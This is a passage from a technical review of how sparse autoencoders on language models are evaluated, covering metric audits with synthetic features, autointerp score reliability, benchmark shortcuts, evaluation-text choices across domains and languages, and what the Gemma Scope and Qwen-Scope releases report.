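SynthSAEBench, which Chanin built with Garriga-Alonso, provides artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random direction. An activation is the sum of the directions present, each multiplied by a random strength, plus a constant. About two-thirds of the features form trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings can't be present together. For example, "cat" and "dog" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. The remaining features occur independently. Some features are far more common than others.

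Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and could represent at most a quarter of the features, presumably the most common ones. To measure true quality, he paired every latent with a different feature to get the best overall match, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. He also built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. In a sparse-probing task, for example, the label is whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three, is present. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this test doesn't cover them.

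The table shows how well each metric ranked the 35 SAEs. A rank correlation of 1 means the metric's ranking matches the ranking by true quality, −1 means it is the reverse, and 0 means the two are unrelated. All the tasks concern features that the SAEs had room for.

| Metric (number of latents used) | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
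| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR appears to track SAE quality reasonably well at its usual setting of ten latents. However, when Chanin scored a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features and always had the correct values, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower. SCR was also sensitive to how its classifiers were trained. In one test that included the perfect SAE and some damaged ones, raising the training batch size from 16 to 64 reduced the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

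TPP at ten latents was unrelated to true quality. It did better (0.42) on features that the SAEs had no room for, so it seems to measure something other than clean separation. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

Sparse probing ranks SAEs fairly well, but its scores cluster near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was over 99 per cent accurate at detecting single features, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

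The results also depended on the artificial model. Chanin trained five SAEs on each of three variants. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were present 1.5 times as often. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because random rankings of five SAEs have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. TPP did better on the variants, where its correlations were between 0.65 and 0.77 with the perfect and damaged SAEs included, compared with 0.18 on the original model. If real models differ in how often their features occur, a metric could correlate with SAE quality in developer A's model but not in developer B's.

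The audit weakens some earlier results. Two of Matryoshka SAEs' five wins on SAEBench were on SCR and TPP. The other three still count in their favour, although Chanin didn't test absorption. *C²R*, which adds a training penalty to discourage redundant latents, cites better SCR and TPP scores as evidence that its latents are more useful in practice. Its absorption and reconstruction results don't depend on those scores.

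Chanin acknowledges that SynthSAEBench is only one kind of artificial model, and that all the training experiments used Gemma-2-2B. Passing these tests also can't prove that a metric is accurate for real language models, whose true features nobody knows.

### Scoring descriptions of latents

Autointerp looks solid in Chanin's reseeding test, with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 on every model. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, reach a much gloomier conclusion by looking at the scores of individual latents. They studied SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, and compared four ways of scoring a description:

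- Simulation asks a language model to predict from the description how active the latent is on each token. The score is the correlation with the real values.
- Detection asks which passages activate the latent, as SAEBench does.
- Fuzzing marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether they fit the description.
- Purity checks whether the latent is most active on passages that fit the description.

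They then varied one part of the procedure at a time. They took the test passages from four collections (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code), drew different random examples from the same collection, had a different model write the description, or reworded it. A reliable score should depend mainly on the latent, so they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

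Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score when the procedure changes. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which by convention counts as good. If $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ were 0.09 instead, the ICC would be 0.25, which counts as poor because it is below 0.5. Each cell lists the results for Pythia first and those for Apertus second.

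| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affects most of the scores, but drawing new examples can change them almost completely. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative values for simulation as less consistent than chance. On Pythia the confidence interval includes zero, so "no detectable consistency" is a safer description. A low ICC between text collections is less worrying, since a latent for programming syntax may rarely activate on Wikipedia. But the scores disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both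 general collections.

The ten best-scoring latents were just as unstable. Two random sets of ten from 250 latents would share 0.4 latents on average. On simulation, detection and purity, the top tens from two draws overlapped by about that much or less. A developer that publishes its ten best-explained latents may therefore be showing latents that happened to get easy examples.

The study's main result is that, across all four metrics and both models, the choices of procedure together account for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture does. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounts for 59 per cent of the variance and the architecture for less than 7 per cent. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons of SAE designs between papers may reflect the procedure more than the design.

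Average scores can be steady, as Chanin found, even when the scores of individual latents are unreliable. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on the first draw and 0.5 on the next, while another does the opposite. Their average is 0.7 both times. If scores typically move by 0.15 between draws, independently for each latent, the average over 1,000 latents moves by only about 0.005. Two SAEs scored with the same procedure can therefore have reliably different averages even when the ICC is near zero. With the procedure held fixed, the simulation scores of Matryoshka and standard SAEs on Pythia differed by 0.44 standard deviations. With the 100 to 267 latents that van der Ben and colleagues had per condition, that would be three to five times the standard error.

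Scoring more latents doesn't average out a change that moves every latent's score in the same direction. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection. If A's developer tested on one collection and B's on another, that alone could create a gap of 0.14.

The choice of text also affects which latents receive a score. Of the sampled Pythia latents, 258 were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. On Apertus, requiring exactly ten active examples per latent removed 51 per cent of the latents. Such a strict rule excludes rarely active latents, which raises the average score if those latents are harder to describe.

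The study used one scoring model throughout and one layer of each subject model. Van der Ben and colleagues treat their variance shares as approximate and don't claim the shares hold for other scorers, layers or designs.

### Test items that give away the answer

Even a perfectly repeatable autointerp score may depend little on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their descriptions and scores. Neuronpedia's examples of an active latent are 17 tokens long and centred on the token where the latent is most active, which is the ninth token in 91 per cent of them. The marks on these examples therefore nearly always include the ninth token. A random generator that restarts from the same seed each time places the marks on the inactive examples, and it almost never marks the ninth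 token.

Chen tried a rule that doesn't use the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 latents in GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive examples) was 0.979. Language models given the descriptions scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, still scored 0.969.

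An older OpenAI benchmark for describing single neurons has a similar weakness, because its list of passages begins with those that activate the neuron most strongly. A rule that predicts activity on the first five passages, whatever they contain, gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true values, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which biases its score upward.

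The language models may not have relied on the ninth-token rule. In the 16 fuzzing examples per scoring model where the rule gives the wrong answer, their answers seldom matched it. The descriptions also contain real information. Chen cut passages at random points, which removes the positional clue, and had Jev, a commercial model, predict the activity of 49 latents. The correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

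Chen proposes that researchers report the best score that any such rule can reach on the same items. This would matter most when two developers' items come from different software. Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's examples than on the randomly cut ones for 44 of the 49 latents, although the two sets also differed in length and content. Jev ranked the latents fairly similarly on both sets (rank correlation of 0.73), and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the positional clue changed the order. The rules based on marks don't apply to SAEBench, which shows its passages unmarked.

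### Controls that ought to fail

Another way to check a metric is to score an SAE that should do badly. Chanin tested two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE. In one, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random numbers and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same. He used fewer tasks than usual to save compute.

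| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Autointerp | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp are among the steadiest metrics in the audit, but they use only the encoder, so they can't detect a scrambled decoder. SCR and TPP can, though Chanin advises against using them. A researcher who drops those two still needs a metric that tests the decoder. Reconstruction error would reveal the scrambling. Of the remaining metrics in this table, only RAVEL would, and SAEBench can't run it on other models.

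The bottom row shows how high a meaningless score can be. Random weights score 0.694 on autointerp, so the trained SAE's 0.790 covers only 31 per cent of the distance from random to perfect. On sparse probing, the trained SAE covers 45 per cent.

Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found in 2026 that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on autointerp, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE was clearly worse than the trained one, so the result presumably depends on how the baseline is built. Until researchers agree on a standard baseline, a developer can make its SAE look better by choosing a weak one.

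Comparison with a random SAE tests whether a trained SAE has learned anything. Heap and colleagues instead randomised the subject model, and found that SAEs on untrained models can get scores similar to those on trained ones. The text itself may explain this, because even an untrained model receives a different vector for each token. An SAE can therefore have a latent that is active only on "Paris", which a language model will describe perfectly. If many of A's latents detect single words while B's represent abstract ideas, A could get the higher autointerp score with less interesting latents.

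### Retraining and the identity of the latents

Retraining an SAE from a different seed also changes its latents. Barez and colleagues say that often less than half of them recur, and Chanin cites a figure of about 30 per cent from Paulo and Belrose. At 30 per cent, more than 11,000 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 would have no counterpart.

If retraining replaces most of a dictionary's latents, a high score reflects what the training recipe tends to produce, but it doesn't show that the particular latents in the published dictionary are the model's own units. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model has a latent for deception might get a different answer from each training run.

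In response, researchers have proposed consistency between runs as a separate metric. It would expose this kind of instability, but it can't replace the other tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can recur even if its description is wrong. An SAE could also be consistently wrong, because setting L0 too low pushes training towards latents that mix features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in artificial examples.

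### More datasets, more runs

Larger test sets are the best-supported way to reduce noise so far. Moving from 5 datasets to 113 and tuning the classifiers more carefully reduced the reseed noise of single-latent probing on the 65,000-latent SAE from 0.009 to 0.001. These changes also made very different SAEs easier to tell apart, but they helped less with similar ones. When sae-probes used 16 latents, a different Matryoshka version still scored highest for each of the three training seeds.

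Sample size also affects the noise in autointerp scores. SAEBench uses 1,000 latents per SAE, while *C²R* uses 128. If noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, scores from 128 latents are about 2.8 times as noisy, which would raise the smallest reliable difference from roughly 0.015 to over 0.04. Chanin suggests replacing random samples of latents with reproducible selections that carry over between training runs. Fixing the sample halved the noise on one of his four SAEs and made little difference on the other three.

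Repeating the evaluation takes little compute. Scoring four SAEs five times on all six metrics took Chanin about 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, and about $30 in fees for the language-model judge. Repeating the training takes more. Each SAE he trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours, so he trained only one of each. *C²R* reports five training runs at an L0 of 100, and its advantage on absorption held up with narrow confidence intervals. A developer whose dictionary has tens of millions of latents may have enough compute for only one training run. Its published score then includes an unknown amount of training noise, which repeating the evaluation can't measure.

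## What a common evaluation distribution would require

Every metric discussed so far is an average over an evaluation distribution, which is a collection of text together with its formatting and sampling rules. The same two developers can rank differently on two reasonable collections. Repeating an evaluation reduces its noise but can't correct for the choice of text.

Suppose developer A's SAE has an FVU of 0.10 on web text and 0.40 on code, while developer B's has 0.20 on both. If the activations have the same mean and variance in both domains, the FVU of a mixture is a weighted average:

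| Share of code | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A is ahead until code makes up a third of the text, and B is ahead after that.

Real domains also differ in variance, which changes their weight in the average. If A's activations varied nine times as much on code as on web text, a test set with only 10 per cent code would give A an FVU of 0.25, the same as the even mix above. A difference between the domains' means also lowers the FVU, because it adds to the variance of the pooled data. If B's activations have a variance of 100 in each domain and its SAE has an error of 20, its FVU is 0.20 in each. If the squared distance between the two means is 400, an even mix has a variance of 200, half of it from the gap between the means, and B's FVU falls to 0.10 although neither domain is reconstructed any better.

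### How much an SAE depends on its training text

A clear demonstration dates from 2024. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used the same width, settings and number of tokens (400 million) for both. One SAE learned from the Pile, a public text collection, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. They then scored both SAEs on both kinds of text:

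| Training text | Test text | L0 | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

Each SAE scores better on its own kind of text, with fewer active latents. On a mixture, which SAE scores better can also depend on the metric. If both scores average in proportion to the amount of text, the Pile SAE has the lower delta loss once a quarter of the test text comes from the Pile, but it has the higher explained variance only once that share reaches 46 per cent. Between those shares, each developer could cite a metric on which its SAE leads.

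The results come from one SAE per dataset and only 20 test passages, so the exact crossing points mean little. But the reversal is large, and Kissane and colleagues say it has made them less hopeful that researchers can train one SAE and reuse it for any task.

Other work suggests that the best training text depends on what the developer wants to measure. *Domain-specific SAEs* (2024) compares ways of adapting SAEs to a specialised domain in Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning a general SAE and training a new one on the domain's text best preserved the model's predictions, but another method found rarer features, which human raters preferred in a blind test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that randomly sampling the training data is better for reconstruction, while sampling for diversity often improves autointerp scores.

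With a common test set, developers could still train their SAEs on whatever they like. If they know the test set in advance, they will probably train on similar text. This is harmless if the test set resembles the text the model handles in real use, but otherwise it makes the scores misleading.

### The same text for every model, or each model's own

Using the same text for every model lets anyone with access to the models repeat the test. It also makes the comparison less noisy, because a passage that is difficult for one model is often difficult for the others. If two models' scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, comparing them passage by passage takes a fifth as many passages as comparing averages over separate samples, for the same precision.

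Text used to compare several models may fall outside one model's training distribution. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that SAEs trained on such text learn quirks of the dataset instead of features of the model. Since many developers don't disclose their training data, they had each model generate text from only a start token and trained SAEs on that text. They trained each SAE twice from different seeds and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run.

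In Pythia-2.8B, 29 per cent of latents had a match when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for three collections of instructions and answers. Pythia is a base model with no instruction training, so those collections were outside its training distribution. Text generated by the smaller Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on the same data, gave only 23 per cent.

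But the model's own text had no such advantage over ordinary web text. In four of five other models, SAEs trained on the model's own text were less stable than those trained on either of two web collections, and in the fifth their stability fell between the two. Cho and colleagues think the web collections were diverse enough to cover what these models know. The SAEs trained on the models' own text did better in 12 of 18 comparisons on classification tasks, however. The results suggest that a broad web collection is a fair common text for base models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest in the study. They don't extend to chat models, which Cho and colleagues didn't test.

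The case for scoring each model on its own distribution is that the score should describe the model as it is used. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has little interest in how well the developer can explain the model's processing of web pages. If a model never handles Finnish in practice, a poor score on Finnish reflects the choice of test more than the product.

Own-distribution scores are poor evidence for a ranking, though, because each developer measures on different traffic. On the same model, A's SAE from the first example has an FVU of 0.13 on traffic from a company whose users submit 10 per cent code and 0.31 on traffic from one whose users submit 70 per cent. Outsiders also can't check a score on private conversations, and a developer could choose the product with the easiest traffic.

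It is unclear which distribution is a model's own. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses the subject model's original training corpus, but for one model whose training data changed in stages, it uses the mixture from the last stage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trains an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o with documents like those in its pretraining data, then applies it to later versions of the model in chat conversations. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their Gemma 2 SAEs mainly on text from Gemma 1's pretraining distribution, which is private.

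Text that the model generates itself is easier to share, but it makes the difficulty of the test depend on the model being tested. A model that produces repetitive text would probably get an easier test. Cho and colleagues found that the opening tokens of the texts they generated with Gemma covered only 0.4 per cent of the model's vocabulary.

Reporting scores by domain would satisfy most of both sides' concerns. Suppose that a share $p_d$ of the tokens comes from domain $d$, where the mean squared error is $E_d$, the variance is $V_d$ and the mean activation is $\mu_d$. Then for any mixture,

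$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_d p_d E_d}{\sum_d p_d\left(V_d+\|\mu_d-\mu\|^2\right)}, \qquad \mu=\sum_d p_d\,\mu_d .$$

Delta loss is simpler, since it is $\sum_d p_d\,\Delta L_d$. If developers published these quantities for a common set of domains, the hospital could use its own domain weights $p_d$. The result would still be approximate, because clinical notes may differ from any medical text in a public collection. A developer could therefore also report a score on its own traffic, clearly separated from the common scores.

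Neither the shared suites, which compare tools on a given model, nor these studies of training text provide a reference corpus for comparing developers. Anyone building one would have to specify at least the following.

### Sources, weights and code

The specification should name each source, its exact version, its weight and the rule for sampling passages from it. "Web text" is too vague, since van der Ben and colleagues found that autointerp scores for individual latents differed even between two general collections. Current practice varies a good deal. For instance, *Aligned Training* trains its SAEs on the Pile and evaluates them on OpenWebText, another public collection.

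Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss separately on several parts of the Pile. Their SAEs did best on a set of generated mathematics problems, possibly because the problems are formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, which the researchers suspect is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English data.

The mathematics result may also apply to code, which can be formulaic too. A developer could improve its average by testing on configuration files and boilerplate instead of unusual algorithms. The specification would need to fix the programming languages and file types, and require the removal of near-duplicates.

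### Languages and scripts

Language affects the labels of latents as well as reconstruction error. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one alphabet into the other letter by letter, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions. The first experiment compared which latents were active at the last token of each version in Gemma-3-27B. Overlap is the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. Averaged over the model's 62 layers, the results were:

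| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language, in the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Language, script and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The English and Russian texts in the fourth row share only their meaning, but they have three times as much overlap as unrelated sentences, so many latents seem to respond to content. Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs have a different design, showed the same general pattern, but the overlaps were lower.

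The second experiment tested the labels. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described content, such as "Olympic athletes". If such a label is accurate in every language, the latent should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often it wasn't:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
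|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Part of this gap comes from the selection, which included only latents that responded to the same sentence in English and Russian, so Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection. The latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53, but missed both at almost the same rate at layer 16.

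Karne suggests that latents respond most reliably to the forms of language most common in training. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for under 0.3 per cent. These shares fit the order of the results but don't prove that training frequency caused it.

Some of the misses are due to the label rather than the language. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58 per cent of the sentences the latent had missed. In the rest, the latent had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions that its label didn't mention.

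The label test covered only Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the Llama replication covered only the overlaps. Still, the results are enough to rule out an English-only test for a model with users in many countries. Developers who explain their models equally well in English could differ widely in Serbian, and an English-only test would miss the difference. Professional translations of the same sentences, like the ones Karne used, are a good basis for this part of the corpus because they keep the content constant.

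### Chat formatting and special tokens

Each chat model has its own template, a set of special tokens that mark where messages begin and end. A common test can use the same conversations for every model, but it should format them with each model's own template, because the model would not have been trained on a rival's. The published results should include the templates.

Deciding whether to score the template's tokens is harder. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, they left out the tokens that introduce the user's message, because those tokens are identical in every document and have much larger activations than others. If included, they could dominate the variance, as massive activations do. But in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the latents most closely related to refusal were active on the control tokens just after a harmful request.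 A score that excluded the whole template would therefore omit the tokens where the model's decision to refuse is easiest to see. Template tokens should have a separate score.

The specification also has to include the source of the model's side of the conversation. LMSYS conversations contain answers from many models, so most of the answers will come from models other than the one under test. Lieberum and colleagues had Gemma answer 1,024 prompts from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. A common test could fix the prompts, let each model write its own answers, and score the two parts separately, so that models are compared both on the same text and on text they wrote themselves.

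The results on Gemma's answers show why a report should include more than one metric. SAEs trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they did worse on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. If so, a developer who reused its base-model SAEs and reported only delta loss would overlook the chat-specific features.

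### Passage length, token positions and tokenisers

Short passages tend to give a lower reconstruction error, but the effect varies with the hook point. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that error for attention outputs rose over roughly the first 100 tokens and then stayed flat. Error for MLP outputs peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly, while residual-stream error kept rising and levelled off more slowly. A test on 32-token passages, the length that van der Ben and colleagues used, would therefore include the positions where an MLP SAE's error is highest but stop before a residual-stream SAE's error had peaked.

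Lieberum and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, and Kissane and colleagues used 2,048. Tests at these lengths provide little evidence about a model working through a whole book or a large codebase. A common test would need some much longer documents, with separate scores for different ranges of token positions so that the long documents don't dominate the average.

All these lengths are in tokens, which differ between models. Cutting passages at a fixed number of characters gives every model the same text. Loss should be measured per byte or per passage, for the reasons given earlier, but the tokeniser also affects the mixture's weights and the meaning of L0. With Gemma 3's tokeniser, Karne's sentences took 1.24 tokens per word in English and 2.26 in Serbian Cyrillic. A corpus with equal numbers of English and Serbian words would therefore be 35 per cent English by tokens. An L0 of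 64 would mean about 79 latent activations per English word and 145 per Serbian word.

Bytes aren't a neutral unit across languages either, because UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic one. With translated sentences, the simplest solution is to weight each sentence equally.

### Layers and sample size

A comparison at one layer can hide how performance changes with depth. In Karne's results, the average miss rate for Serbian rose from 21 per cent about a quarter of the way through the model to 30 per cent at 85 per cent of its depth. If A's developer reported the result from the earlier layer and B's the result from the later one, A would seem to handle languages better even if the models were identical. Cho and colleagues placed most of their SAEs three-quarters of the way through, while Kissane and colleagues chose the middle.

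Comparing layers at the same relative depth removes the obvious mismatch, but two models may not perform the same computations there. Testing each model at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth would at least show whether the ranking changes between layers.

The number of passages matters more than the number of tokens, because tokens in the same passage tend to be easy or difficult together. Suppose the average delta loss per passage has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the overall average would then be 0.045 with the 20 passages that Kissane and colleagues used, and 0.004 with the 2,048 that Lieberum and colleagues used.

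A large sample can still contain too few passages from small domains. If Serbian made up 1 per cent of a random sample of 2,048 passages, its score would come from about 20 of them. It's better to draw the same number of passages from every domain and apply the mixture weights afterwards.

### Contamination and held-out text

The subject model may have been trained on the test text. If it has memorised a passage, its loss there is close to zero, and an SAE error that disrupts recall could raise the loss far more than the same error would on new text. Training the SAE on the test text has the opposite effect, since an SAE tends to reconstruct activations better when it has been trained on them. The two effects won't cancel out predictably.

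Outsiders can check whether a model was trained on the test text only if the developer discloses the training data. Pythia's developers disclose that it was trained on the Pile, so a test on the Pile would use data that Pythia was trained on and other models may not have been. Meta doesn't disclose the training data for Llama. A corpus of text written after every model's training data was collected would avoid the problem, but organisers would have to replace it with each new generation of models and rescore a few older models so that results could be compared over time.

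Like *MIB*, a corpus could have a public part and a held-out part. If both were drawn from the same sources by the same rules, a much better score on the public text than on the held-out text would suggest that the developer had tuned its SAE to the public text. Testing a commercial model on the held-out part raises the access problem described earlier.

### Rare inputs that an average hides

The inputs that matter most for safety are often too rare to affect an average much. If an SAE has a delta loss of 0.1 on ordinary tokens and 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises only to 0.1005, even though the reconstruction is useless on the tokens an auditor might want to examine.

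Kissane and colleagues found a real example in the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activation after harmful instructions and after harmless ones. On chats, the Pile SAE explained only about 6 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE. Yet they needed more than 32 of the Pile SAE's latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. They attribute this to harmful instructions being so uncommon in the Pile that using one of the SAE's 32,768 latents for them would do little to improve its reconstruction. A wider SAE might include such a latent, but they didn't test one.

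A common test should include separate sets of rare inputs, such as harmful requests, attempts to deceive the model and questions about dangerous biology, each with harmless counterparts. Evaluators should leave scores on these sets out of the main average. For each set, they could compute the difference between the average activations for the rare inputs and for their harmless counterparts, then measure how well the SAE preserves it, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal.

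One dataset per concept isn't enough, because an SAE feature may respond to the style of a dataset instead of the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used several datasets to test whether SAE features in Gemma 2 track answerability, a model's ability to recognise questions it can answer. Simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream outperformed the SAE features. Including such a classifier as a baseline would help show whether a low score comes from the SAE or the model. If the classifier also fails, the model may not represent the concept clearly at that layer.

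Models may also behave differently on these inputs. A model that almost never refuses may have no clear refusal direction for an SAE to preserve, so evaluators should report each model's refusal rate alongside its reconstruction score.

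## What developers publish and what a common report would contain

A common corpus is useful only if developers publish how they measured their scores on it. Google and Alibaba have released large collections of SAEs for their own open-weight models, and the accompanying papers show how much of this information developers currently provide.

### Three published suites

Google's first collection, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity level. Producing it took over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new suite as a tool for debugging models and auditing AI agents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models. None of these releases was meant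 for comparing companies, so a gap in this table does not mean that a developer broke a promise.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity metrics | Delta loss, FVU | Delta loss, FVU | Not given |
| Normalisation | FVU: error of predicting the mean | FVU: error of predicting the mean | Not given |
| L0 | Several values for each SAE location | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
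| Width | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Layers | All in two models, three in the largest | All | All |
| Evaluation text | 2,048 passages like Gemma 1's pretraining text | 2,048 passages like Gemma 3's pretraining text | Not given |
| Training seeds | Not given | Extra seeds at one width and L0 | Not given |
| Error bars | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The Google entries come from the main text of its two papers. The Qwen entries come from the training section of its paper, since the other sections are about applications.

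Google's two columns don't support even a rough comparison between releases, although they look almost identical, because McDougall and colleagues changed the test text and the training recipe along with the subject model. The new recipe added a penalty on latents that are active too often, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The 2024 SAEs had included a cluster of latents that were active extremely often. McDougall and colleagues also found that frequently active latents get slightly lower autointerp scores, so the penalty could raise the average score without any change in how interpretable the models are.

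The Qwen suite allows even fewer comparisons within a model. Each of its five ordinary models has SAEs of one width at two values of L0, which gives a two-point frontier. The two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their modules, each have a narrow SAE with an L0 of 50 and a wide one with an L0 of 100. If the wide SAE reconstructs better, comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from its width and how much from its higher L0.

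*Qwen-Scope* offers evidence of usefulness instead. For example, the Qwen team picked the latents that were active much more often on toxic text than on clean text, and labelled a new passage toxic if any of them was active. In English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90 in both models tested. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged passages that are toxic and the share of toxic passages that are flagged. Half of the 1,000 test passages were toxic, so flagging every passage would score 0.67. The reported score is slightly inflated because it comes from the best layer, which was chosen on the same test passages. Another developer's F1 score would be comparable only if it used the same passages and the same rule for choosing a layer.

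Outsiders can fill many of these gaps because the models and SAEs are public. They can't do this for GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose developers published the scores discussed earlier but not the models.

### Two models with 27 billion parameters

Qwen3.5-27B and the chat version of Gemma 3 27B are the closest match between the two companies' suites. Qwen3.5-27B is the only model in the Qwen suite whose SAEs come from an instruction-tuned version. A reader who wants to know which of the two is better explained might apply the six premises of the opening argument.

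Google reports delta loss and FVU, but the Qwen team reports neither in its account of its training, so their published results cannot be compared on the same quantity. An outsider could compute both metrics for both models.

The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms from its SAE training data but did not state a threshold. It found most of them in two smaller models, often on the first token of a passage, so the 27B model may have few. McDougall and colleagues mask special tokens when they compute their scores. If an evaluator applied only that rule to a Qwen model, the test would still include any extreme activation on an ordinary first word, even though the SAE's training data excluded such activations.

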